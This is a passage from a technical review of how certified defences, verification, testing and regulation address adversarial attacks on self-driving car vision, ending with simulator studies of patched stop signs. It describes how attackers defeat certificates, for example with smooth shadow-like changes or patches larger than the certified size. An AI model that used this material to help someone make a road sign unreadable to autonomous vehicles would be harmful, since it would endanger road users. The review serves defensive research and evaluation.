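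### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can certify almost any image classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved its standard formula in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel value and returns the label the classifier gives most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label A, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. An attacker now alters the image by a distance d, the square root of the sum of all squared changes to pixel values. This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, but the old and new clouds still overlap, which limits how many votes can change. In the worst case, all the copies that vote for A lie on the side that the cloud is moving away from. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), while that of the runner-up rises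 to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A stays ahead as long as d is smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1. The two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length R, spread evenly, alters each value by less than half a brightness level out of 255. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.73, which exceeds R, so this certificate is no use against a printed patch.

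It is also slow, because the system has to run the network many times to estimate p_A. The table shows the largest radius it can certify with 99.9% confidence if every copy votes for A. The times assume 14 ms per copy, roughly what the small YOLO detector takes on a Jetson AGX Xavier.

| Noisy copies | Largest R for σ = 0.5 | Time, one copy after another |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | None | 0.1 s |
| 10 | 0.0015 | 0.14 s |
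| 100 | 0.75 | 1.4 s |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 14 s |
| 100,000 | 1.9 | 23 min |

Only seven copies fit into 100 ms, and even seven unanimous votes are too few to show at this confidence that A has a majority. A GPU can process several copies at once, but only if the car has enough spare computing power. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 s on a desktop GPU. At a radius of 0.5, they certified 49% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

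Even 99.9% confidence is not very high for a camera, because at 30 frames a second it allows up to one invalid certificate every 33 s on average.

### A wrong answer with a valid certificate

A smoothed classifier can output a radius along with its label, but a large radius does not show that an image is free of tampering. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein demonstrated this in 2020 with their shadow attack, which makes a large but smooth change to the image, similar to a soft shadow or a slight tint. The altered image looks natural to a person, but the classifier gives the same wrong label to it and to most of its noisy copies, so the system reports a large radius for that label.

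The theorem still holds. Images close to the altered one get the same label as it does, but the original image is not close. Darkening a whole 224-by-224 image by 10 brightness levels out of 255 is a change of length 15, about 24 times the radius in the example above. The original image's certificate is also valid, since the altered image lies outside its radius. The attack disproves only the assumption that a change people barely notice must also be a short distance, so a car can't use the radius to detect such attacks.

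### Masking a patch without knowing where it is

Certificates against patches use a different limit. The attacker may repaint one region of the image in any way, but the region has a maximum size. PatchCleanser uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one of them covers the whole patch, wherever it is. It then classifies the image in two rounds:

1. Apply each mask in turn and classify every masked copy. If all the labels agree, return that label.
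2. Otherwise, take each copy whose label differs from the majority and add every mask in the set as a second mask. If all the results agree with that copy's label, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

The proof requires the classifier to give a clean image the right label under every pair of masks, which the designers can check if the image is labelled. Suppose this holds and an attacker adds a patch. One mask, M, hides the patch completely, so the copy under M gets the right label. A copy with a wrong minority label fails the second round, because adding M hides the patch and restores the right label. If the majority is wrong, the copy under M is in the minority and passes. The output is therefore correct whatever the patch looks like.

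On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues reached 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The best earlier certified defences were only about 55% accurate even on clean images.

The number of masks determines how much computation the defence needs. If the patch is at most p pixels wide and neighbouring masks are s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. A patch covering 2% of a 224-by-224 image is about 32 pixels wide. With masks 33 pixels apart, each must be 64 pixels wide, and 36 of them cover every possible patch position. Masks only 32 pixels wide would hide less of the scene, but the defence would need more than 37,000 of them.

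With 36 masks, an ordinary image takes 36 passes through the classifier. If the masked copies get different labels, the image can take up to 666 passes, counting each pair of masks once. At 5 ms per pass, an ordinary image takes 0.18 s and the worst case takes 3.3 s, unless the GPU can process many copies together. An attacker who can't change the final label may still be able to make the defence miss its deadline by causing this disagreement.

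### Cheaper masks and weaker promises

*PatchCURE* (2023) saves time by masking the output of an intermediate layer instead of the image. The early layers run once, and only the later ones run again for each mask. If the early layers account for 90% of the computation, processing 36 masks is equivalent to 4.5 full passes. For the proof to hold, each value in the early layers must depend on only a small region of the image, so that a patch can't affect all of them. This restriction lowers accuracy, and designers have to decide how many layers to restrict. The fastest version runs at nearly the speed of an undefended classifier. It beats earlier certified defences of similar speed by 16 to 23 percentage points in clean and certified accuracy, but it is less accurate and robust than the slower versions.

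*CertMask* (2025) also tries to reduce the computation needed, using a certification method whose workload grows linearly. It leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work, although a car would have to deal with both.

*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) distinguishes certified recovery, which guarantees the right label, from certified detection, which guarantees only a warning. Earlier detection methods could not certify images that the network misclassifies or whose masked copies get different labels. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to such images. But the car still needs a safe response to each warning, and Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker could trigger warnings continuously. This would be a serious problem in a vehicle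 without a human driver.

### From labels to boxes

All these methods label a whole picture, but a car's vision system must locate each object. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to pictures with several labels, which suits a street scene better but still doesn't locate the objects.

In 2023, Xiang and others published ObjectSeeker, a defence for object detectors. It draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image and blanks out one side of each line at a time. A patch that lies entirely on the blanked side can't affect what the detector finds on the other side, whatever the patch's size or shape. ObjectSeeker runs the detector on every masked copy and adds boxes that the detector did not find in the original image. The certificate covers only hiding attacks, and it holds for an object if enough of the object remains visible in a copy without the patch. Xiang and others reported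 10 to 40 percentage points more certified robustness than the previous method, with about one point lost on clean images.

Wu and colleagues also found that ObjectSeeker loses little on clean images, with an mAP of 0.557 compared with 0.562 for the undefended detector. But it did not protect much against their patches. It cut the ASR from 59% to 34% for square patches on people and from 73% to 65% for the SysAdv patch on stop signs. For patches at a fixed position on cars, the ASR stayed at 91%. AdROD's always-on mode, which has no proof, did better against all ten attacks.

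This doesn't contradict the certificate, which applies only to objects that pass the check. Wu and colleagues note that ObjectSeeker is weaker when the patch overlaps the object, as it does on a stop sign. They also count a badly placed box as a success for the attacker, and a detector given only half an object may well draw one. They did not report what share of their objects ObjectSeeker could certify, so readers can conclude little from its proof about these scenes.

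Speed is the bigger obstacle. ObjectSeeker takes 96.6 times as long per frame as the undefended detector. If that ratio holds on the Xavier, a frame takes about 1.4 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 19 m. The defence would have to be 14 times faster to meet a 100 ms deadline. The 1.4 s figure is an estimate, and measured frame times for certified defences on vehicle computers are hard to find. PatchCURE's fast version looks more promising, but it would first have to work for detectors.

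### Bounding a network layer by layer

Formal verification tries to prove a property of a network by calculation, without changing the network. The simplest method starts with a range for every pixel value and calculates the range of each unit's output, layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.5 and 0.7, its output must lie between 0.1 and 0.7. If the lowest possible final score for "stop" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the network will label every image within the starting ranges "stop".

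The ranges quickly become too wide because they ignore how units vary together. Two units may both rise with the same pixel, but simple ranges allow one to be at its maximum while the other is at its minimum. Better tools bound each unit with linear functions of earlier values, which preserves some of these connections. Many networks also use units that output zero whenever their sum is negative. If a unit's sum could be positive or negative, the tool can split the problem into two cases and bound each separately, a method called branch and bound. With n such units, there can be 2ⁿ cases.

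*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current verification tools perform. The table gives the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on a cloud server with a GPU. "Refuted" means the tool found an input that violates the property.

| Task | Network and input | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
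| Photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters, 150,528 input values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduced YOLOv2 detector | Much smaller backbone, 52 × 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million parameters, 30–64 pixels wide | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Collins Aerospace benchmark | 1.8 million parameters, 1.2 million input values | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The number of parameters is therefore not the main obstacle. Fifteen of the VGG-16 proofs took between 9 and 26 seconds, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. However, some of these properties let the attacker change only one pixel, which makes them much easier to prove than if the whole image could change.

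The YOLO result is the closest to a driving application. The property to prove is that at least one box still identifies the same object with sufficient confidence after any small change to the pixels. Proofs often took only 2 to 7 s on much smaller images, but a 640-by-640 image has about 150 times as many pixels. The proof also covers only the detector's raw output, before non-maximum suppression (NMS).

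The traffic-sign classifiers use weights of only +1 and −1 in most layers to save computation. Two of the three were over 95% accurate on German signs. The allowed changes ranged from 1 to 15 brightness levels. The winner usually found a successful attack within a few seconds.

Training can make networks easier to verify, but it lowers their accuracy. One of the competition's image classifiers, trained for this purpose, has a clean accuracy of 84% and a certified accuracy of 66% when each pixel value may change by up to 2 levels out of 255. For changes of up to 8 levels, a network of the same design has a clean accuracy of 57% and a certified accuracy of 35%.

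The verification software can also have bugs. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for at least one wrong or unsupported answer, including the winner, which had one. The runner-up, vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, had no penalties. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its numbers.

Verification usually takes place before a car goes on sale, so it doesn't have to run in real time. But each such proof covers one test image and slight variations of it, while a camera running at 30 frames a second records 108,000 new images an hour.

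### Beyond the stated limit

An attacker who knows the certified patch size can print a larger patch. If a picture is cropped to a stop sign 75 cm across, a patch covering 2% of it is only 11 cm wide. Eykholt and colleagues spread their stickers over several parts of the sign, whereas PatchCleanser's main results are for a single square patch, though Xiang and colleagues analyse two patches and other shapes separately. Distant objects are a problem for any masking method, since a mask large enough to cover the patch may also cover the whole sign.

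Changes in lighting, colour and viewpoint are also mostly outside these limits. Almutairi and Barnawi list brightness changes, rotation and scaling among the ways to create adversarial images. Researchers can verify networks against camera movement, but so far only for tiny changes in position or angle, whereas a car at 50 km/h moves 46 cm between two frames. One indoor benchmark in the competition allows movements of around 0.01 mm or rotations of around 0.00025 degrees, and the winner proved 93 of 100 properties.

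Another benchmark replaces pixel limits with a generative network that draws the road ahead from five numbers, one for the distance to a vehicle and four for the surroundings. The tools check whether a second network estimates the distance correctly for every picture within a small range of these numbers. The winning tool proved eight of 21 properties and refuted 12. These changes are closer to the variation a car encounters, but the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, at no more than 64 by 64 pixels.

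A certificate for a camera network also does not cover false LiDAR or radar signals. Certifying a defence against those signals requires separate limits on the attacker, such as how many points they can add and where.

A certified frame also does not guarantee a safe stop. The proof does not cover the tracker or the planner, and uncertified frames may well occur in a row because consecutive views of a sign are so similar. The competition does include proofs about complete control loops, in which a network must keep a simulated system safe starting from any allowed state. Those networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and take two to six numbers as input, so they do not process camera images.

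## How many tests would be enough?

Since proofs cover so few of the images a car records, manufacturers have to find most of their cars' weaknesses by testing. The number of possible tests grows quickly because each new factor multiplies it. Suppose a team wants to try ten types of object, 20 attacks, five speeds, five kinds of weather, four kinds of lighting and three sensor layouts. Twenty attacks is a realistic figure, since Khan and colleagues distinguish 20 methods in their review. The team then has

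10 × 20 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 60,000 settings

Running each of 60,000 test cases thirty times, at one minute per run, takes 30,000 hours. On a test track that is open eight hours a day, this would take more than ten years, even with no time spent changing signs or waiting for fog. A hundred simulators running day and night at normal speed would need 12.5 days. At an assumed price of $2 per simulator-hour, this would cost $60,000, which a car manufacturer can easily afford.

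But the list leaves out many factors, including the distance to the object, the viewing angle and the surrounding traffic. Testing five values for each of these three raises the number of settings to 7.5 million, and thirty runs of each setting take 3.75 million hours. A software update can change the networks, so in principle the team has to repeat all the tests after each update.

Testers can save time by covering combinations of only a few factors. To try every pair of values at least once, they need at least 200 settings, because they must test each of the 20 attacks on each of the ten object types. Running each setting 30 times takes 100 hours. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 1,000 settings, or 500 hours. This approach works well if failures depend on only two or three factors. A patch that hides a stop sign only at dusk, in rain and at one speed depends on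 five, so either programme could easily miss it.

### What thirty clean runs prove

Suppose the car fails in a share p of all runs in one setting. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The table applies the exact formula to the 60,000 settings.

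| Clean runs per setting | Upper bound on failure rate | Total test time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 30,000 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 300,000 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 million hours |

Thirty clean runs are therefore weak evidence. The laboratory car of Tsai and colleagues stopped correctly in all 30 runs without an attack, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of one stop in eleven. The number of settings makes this worse. If the car failed one run in ten in each of the 60,000 settings, about 2,500 settings would still produce thirty clean runs by luck.

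The same formula shows how hard it is to prove safety by driving on public roads. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied it to traffic deaths in 2016. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death.

### An attacker does not choose at random

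The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the car will meet. If setting i occurs with probability qᵢ and the car fails there with probability pᵢ, random tests estimate the average

P_random = Σ qᵢ · pᵢ

An attacker who knows where the car is weakest can choose that setting every time and therefore faces

P_attacker = max pᵢ

If the car always fails in one of the 60,000 settings and never in the others, a thousand random runs would miss the problem 98% of the time, and even 60,000 would miss it 37% of the time. The average failure rate is one in 60,000, but an attacker who uses that setting succeeds on every attempt.

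The settings also don't specify what is printed on the patch. A colour patch of 100 by 100 pixels holds 30,000 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible patches has more than 72,000 digits. Nearly all of them look like random noise, which has little effect on a network. A team could put 3,000 random patterns on a stop sign, see no failure and correctly conclude that fewer than 0.1% of random patterns work. An attacker who follows the network's gradient may still find a working pattern within a few hundred steps.

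The rule does hold for an attacker who picks patterns at random from a known collection, for example by printing patches from published papers. Against anyone more capable, the testers have to search for the worst case. Finding a working attack shows that the car is vulnerable, but finding none doesn't show that it is robust, because the search may have been poor, as it probably was for some of the adaptive attacks on AdROD.

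### Tests without an answer key

Automatic searches can produce test images far faster than people can label them, so researchers look for ways to recognise an error without knowing the right answer. Software engineers call the difficulty of determining the right answer the oracle problem.

DeepXplore, which Pei and colleagues published in 2017, compares several networks trained for the same task. It starts with an image on which they all agree and changes it by gradient steps until one of them gives a different answer. At least one network must then be wrong. Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks on five datasets and took about a second on average to find each error on a laptop. But the method can't find errors that all the networks share, and the fact that adversarial examples transfer between networks suggests that there are many of these.

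A metamorphic test needs only one network. It replaces the known right answer with a relation that must hold between two outputs. For example, if a tester mirrors a street scene, the boxes around the cars should be mirrored too. DeepTest (2018) applied this idea to networks that compute a steering angle. Its designers blurred, rotated and shifted camera images or added artificial rain and fog, and then checked that

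(θ_human − θ_changed)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ_human is the human driver's steering angle for the original image, θ_changed is the network's angle for the changed one, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The factor λ sets how much extra error the tester accepts. The team found thousands of violations in three networks from a public self-driving competition. Many of these are harmless deviations when λ is small, but raising λ too far makes the test miss real errors.

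Zhou and Sun used a simpler relation in 2019 to test the LiDAR perception of Baidu's Apollo. They added random points to a scan outside the area that the software was supposed to examine. These points should not have made Apollo miss any obstacle inside that area, so the test needed no labelled scans. With ten extra points, Apollo lost obstacles in 27 of 1,000 scans, and with 1,000 extra points it lost them in 335.

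An adversarial example violates the metamorphic relation that a change too small to matter to a person should not change the label. The tester must decide which changes are small enough. Light rain should not alter the list of objects, but heavy fog should make the car slow down. A metamorphic test still passes if the network misses the same pedestrian in both the original and the altered image.

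### Counting active neurons

Even with a way to recognise errors, testers need to know when to stop. Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. Pei and colleagues transferred this idea to neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of units that at least one test has activated:

NC(T) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (number of all neurons)

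T is the set of test inputs, out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, and t is a threshold. If 9,000 of a network's 10,000 neurons exceed the threshold for at least one test input, coverage is 90%.

DeepHunter (2019) used coverage to guide a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly modifies test inputs. It kept the modified images that raised coverage and modified them further. DeepStellar (2019) extended the approach to recurrent networks, which carry information from one input to the next. It recorded which internal states the network passed through and how often the network moved between them, then measured how many of these states and transitions the tests reached.

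The comparison with code has a weakness, because a bug in a line of code can't show up until the line runs, but a network's errors usually come from many neurons acting together. Two images can reach full coverage if each activates the neurons the other leaves inactive, but even 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ possible patterns of active and inactive neurons.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes several later, finer criteria. One divides each neuron's output range into k sections and counts how many the tests have reached. Since one test reaches at most one section per neuron, full coverage takes at least k tests. Other criteria compare the network's response to a test with its responses to the training data, and give more credit to tests that produce unusual responses.

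Finer criteria can require a lot of computation. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), which applies these ideas to chatbots' networks, reports that the computation for an early criterion called SS grows with the number of ordered pairs of tests times the square of the number of neurons. For 1,000 tests and 100,000 neurons, that is about 10¹⁶ steps.

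### Does coverage predict robustness?

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether coverage correlates with robustness across 100 networks. They trained 25 on two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and attacked each with three methods. They produced the other 75 by retraining each network three times, adding the altered images from a different attack each time. For every network they computed eight coverage criteria, two measures of robustness and 15 measures of attack and defence.

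Dong and colleagues compared the measures using Kendall's rank correlation, which checks, for every pair of networks, whether the one with higher coverage is also more robust. A result of +1 means it always is, −1 means it never is, and 0 means the two outcomes are equally common. They found only limited correlation, and higher coverage after retraining did not reliably come with more robustness.

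The work took 150 GPU-hours for training, 1,810 for the attacks and 4,150 for computing the measures. A camera frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels has 900 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so a similar study of driving networks would probably take many more GPU-hours.

One reply is that coverage describes a set of tests and robustness describes a network, so there is no reason to expect them to match. A fairer question is whether tests with higher coverage find more errors in the same network, but the evidence for that is not much better. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reports that Li and colleagues found no link between the coverage of a set of natural images and the number that a network misclassified. Harel-Canada and colleagues found fewer useful tests when they took coverage into account.

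The 2022 study is closer to driving because it tested a YOLOv3 detector on people in crowds. Altered images exposed several thousand failures, and retraining on them made the detector more robust. Requiring the images to also raise coverage had no demonstrable benefit. The improvement seems to have come from training on more difficult images.

Another reply is that the early criteria were badly designed. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed NLC, which measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons vary and how they vary together. It doesn't require testers to choose a threshold, and it did better than older criteria in their experiments. Kim and colleagues object that adding tests can lower its value. For example, if two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two more tests with outputs +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

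Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that don't raise the score, but the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a different order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a manufacturer can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues still consider it useful for guiding a program that generates tests. They also mention a criterion based on the variety of the inputs instead of the neurons. Its designers report that it correlates strongly with the errors found.

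Coverage may therefore help to produce varied tests, but 95% coverage is no evidence that a car will resist an attack. Researchers have continued to propose new coverage criteria. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists them by year, from DeepXplore in 2017 to several published in 2024.

### Searching for dangerous scenarios

Newer test generators often search for dangerous traffic situations instead of inactive neurons. A typical generator starts with a few random scenarios, each described by numbers such as the moment a pedestrian steps out and the speed at which they walk. It runs each scenario in a simulator and records how close the car comes to the pedestrian. It then keeps the scenarios with the smallest gaps, changes their numbers slightly and runs them again. A thousand one-minute runs take about 17 hours on one computer.

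DoppelTest (Huai et al., 2023) used Apollo to drive every car in the simulation. If two cars collided, at least one copy of Apollo had to be at fault, so there was no need for the usual argument about whether the other driver had made the crash unavoidable. The search found 123 violations that pointed to bugs.

Searches of this kind tend to find the same crash repeatedly, with slightly different values. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) also rewards scenarios that differ from earlier ones, and reports finding more failures and more distinct types of failure than the previous best method. It also cites an experiment with a simple driving game in which higher neuron coverage did not correlate with better play.

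Counts of failures found this way help engineers repair software, but they are not failure rates. If a search produces 100 crashes in 1,000 runs, it doesn't follow that the car crashes in 10% of such situations, because the search was designed to find crashes. If it finds none, the rule of three does not apply, because the runs are not a random sample. Most of these tools also change the traffic, not the patterns on objects, so a good result is little evidence of robustness to adversarial patches.

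### Simulators that learn from recordings

A test in simulation is only useful if the car would behave similarly on the road. Older simulators draw scenes from hand-made 3D models. Neural simulators learn a scene from recordings of a real drive and can then show it from new positions or with a car moved into the lane. NeuroNCAP (Ljungbergh et al., 2024) uses a neural simulator to create near-collisions inspired by European crash-avoidance tests. Driving networks that had done well on ordinary recordings showed serious flaws in these scenarios.

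Generative simulators can also produce scenes that nobody has recorded. In February 2026 Waymo presented one that creates matching camera and LiDAR data. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. Testers can use such a system to create rare weather or unusual obstacles instead of waiting for them, which removes part of the time and effort needed in the 60,000-setting example.

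It is less clear how well generated images suit tests of adversarial patches. A generative model may smooth away or invent the fine details that make a patch work, so a patch that fails in the simulator might succeed on the road, or the reverse. To check this, testers have to repeat a random sample of the simulated attacks with printed patches and real cameras. If the two results agree in all 300 cases of such a sample, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the rate of disagreement, but again only for cases like those in the sample.

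### Is there a common benchmark?

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, whose results for patch filters appeared earlier, is one of the largest attempts so far to test defences under the same conditions, with 94,000 images and 94 types of patch. Zheng and colleagues found that the detector's average precision on attacked objects was a good guide to how well a filter protects it, while the filter's accuracy in locating patches was a poor one. Researchers who report only that accuracy may therefore improve it without protecting the detector any better.

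However, a fixed collection of images can't include the patches an adaptive attacker would use against future defences, because the attacker makes a new patch for each defence. The benchmark therefore has to include a program that attacks every new entry. RobustBench does this for ordinary image classifiers with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, and many researchers report their results on it. Its attacks change pixels by a small amount, so they don't represent printed patches, and its networks only label whole pictures.

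Driving perception still has no equally accepted benchmark. AdROD, PBCAT and PatchBlock each use their own mix of images, attacks and scores. A shared benchmark would also have to specify the hardware and a time limit, because otherwise a filter that takes 30 seconds per image could rank first.

### What regulators ask manufacturers to show

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), contains the most important binding rules on vehicle cybersecurity. Many countries, including the members of the EU, apply it when they approve new vehicle types. The manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity, which authorities must reassess at least every three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must also carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", reduce the risks it finds and perform "appropriate and sufficient testing"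 of its protections. The approval authority then checks a sample, concentrating on the risks rated high in the assessment. After the sale, the manufacturer must report on new attacks at least once a year.

The regulation does not specify how many tests are sufficient. Its annex lists dozens of threats, such as stolen cryptographic keys and infected USB sticks, but no adversarial inputs to neural networks. The closest entries are interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. The annex's example of the latter is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. The listed remedies, controls on remote access and measures against unauthorised access, would not stop someone from putting a sticker on a public road sign.

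Manufacturers can't simply ignore such attacks, though, because they must also consider "any other relevant risk" and find another remedy if a listed one is insufficient. An authority could therefore ask for tests with adversarial patches. But a manufacturer might reply that the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and that a sticker on a sign doesn't touch any of them.

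Two industry documents offer more detailed guidance. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, describes how to manage cybersecurity from a car's design to its disposal. Regulation 155 mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what the authorities' staff should know. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it must argue, with evidence, that errors in an AI component do not create an unreasonable risk. Both documents are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them binding, and neither specifies a standard set of adversarial tests with a pass mark.

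The newest rules cover automated driving itself. In June 2026 the UN forum voted for a regulation that requires automated driving systems to drive at least as well as a competent human. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show this with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Their virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria, and manufacturers must keep monitoring the cars after the sale.

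Regulation 185, the binding version of the rules, is not yet in force in December 2026 because the countries in the underlying treaty can still object. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object. With 62 parties, the number reported by CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, that would take 13 objections. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which was too early for the binding version. A UN official told the news agency AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027.

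A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is meant for countries outside that treaty, such as the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a non-binding template that each country has to turn into its own law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, says a country may adopt all or part of the regulation and must give written reasons if it cannot.

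Both texts leave the choice of tests largely to the manufacturer, which must present a "safety case", a set of claims about the system with arguments and evidence for each. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. The rules require cybersecurity, and regulators will audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. None of these descriptions mentions a compulsory test with adversarial examples.

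| Document | Status in December 2026 | Adversarial tests of neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | In force | Not named; possible through the risk assessment |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Published, voluntary | No standard battery |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, voluntary | No standard battery |
| UN Regulation 185 | Expected in force in January 2027 | No compulsory test in the official descriptions |
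| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Adopted; each country decides | As for Regulation 185 |

This flexibility is justified because a fixed list of patches would soon be out of date, and manufacturers could train their networks to pass it without becoming safer against other attacks. But it also allows two manufacturers to submit very different evidence, and an authority without its own experts may struggle to judge whether a search for attacks was thorough. A rule could avoid both problems by prescribing how much effort goes into the search instead of which patches to test, for example by setting a minimum budget for an independent team that knows the defence.

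The EU's AI Act of 2024 names adversarial examples among the threats that high-risk AI systems must withstand. However, it leaves cars mainly to the separate law on vehicle approval, so this requirement does not apply to them directly. The UN rules may still become more specific. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group plans at least two rounds of amendments to the new regulations, with final drafts due by January 2029.

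## When does fooling the detector make the car misbehave?

An authority that asks for tests with adversarial patches must also decide what counts as a failure. A component-level test counts the frames in which the detector misses the object, while a system-level test checks whether the car runs the stop sign or hits the pedestrian. A patch can cause many missed detections without changing the car's behaviour, because the sign stays in view for many frames and the tracker bridges gaps between detections. The planner may also have other information, such as a map that marks the stop line.

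### One sign in 40 frames

Suppose a car with a camera that records 20 frames a second approaches a stop sign with an adversarial patch on it at 50 km/h. The sign is in view for 40 frames, or 2 s, in which the car travels 28 m. The patch has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.7, so the detector finds the sign in each frame with probability 0.3. The tracker confirms an object after three consecutive detections.

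Assume for now that the misses are independent, like tosses of a loaded coin. Three given frames in a row all contain a detection with a probability of only 0.3³, or 2.7%, but the car gets many tries. Let Q(n) be the chance that the tracker has confirmed nothing after n frames. Then

Q(n) = Q(n−1) − 0.7 · 0.3³ · Q(n−4)

The last term is the chance that confirmation comes at frame n, which requires three detections, a miss just before them and no earlier confirmation. With Q(0) = Q(1) = Q(2) = 1 and Q(3) = 0.973, the formula gives Q(40) = 0.46, so the car confirms the sign in 54% of approaches.

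Some of those confirmations come too late for the car to stop at the line. A hard stop from 50 km/h takes 13.8 m, which is about the last 20 frames, so the sign must be confirmed within the first 20.

| ASR per frame | Sign confirmed within 40 frames | Sign confirmed within 20 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 79% |
| 0.7 | 54% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 2% |

If misses are independent, this tracker offers little protection against the patch. The car fails to confirm the sign in time on 69% of approaches, which is almost exactly the ASR. A tracker that accepted any three detections, consecutive or not, would confirm the sign within 20 frames 96% of the time, but it would also confirm more phantoms.

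Real misses are not independent. Neighbouring frames look almost alike, so a patch that hides the sign in one frame usually hides it in the next, and its strength changes with distance. Here are three approaches that each contain 28 misses and 12 detections:

- The detections are spread evenly. There are never three in a row, and the car doesn't stop.
- The detections fall in frames 9 to 20. The tracker confirms the sign 20 m before the line, and the car can stop if it remembers the sign through the misses that follow.
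- The detections fall in frames 29 to 40. The tracker confirms the sign 6 m before the line, which is too late.

The ASR is 0.7 every time, so it can't predict what the car does.

### Stop signs in a simulator

Few researchers used to test whether fooling the detector makes the car misbehave. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers and found such system-level tests in only 25% of the work, and in 7% of the work on camera detectors, compared with 100% of the work on drone security.

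They then ran three published attacks on stop signs in a driving simulator: RP2 (the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' sticker method), ShapeShifter and SIB. The tests covered five speeds from 10 to 30 mph and nine combinations of light and weather. All three attacks were highly effective at the component level, and ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 m. Yet RP2 and SIB never made the car cross the stop line, and ShapeShifter did so only at 10 mph. The attacks worked best close to the sign, when the tracker was already following it. At higher speeds, the car spent too few frames near the sign for the tracker to delete it.

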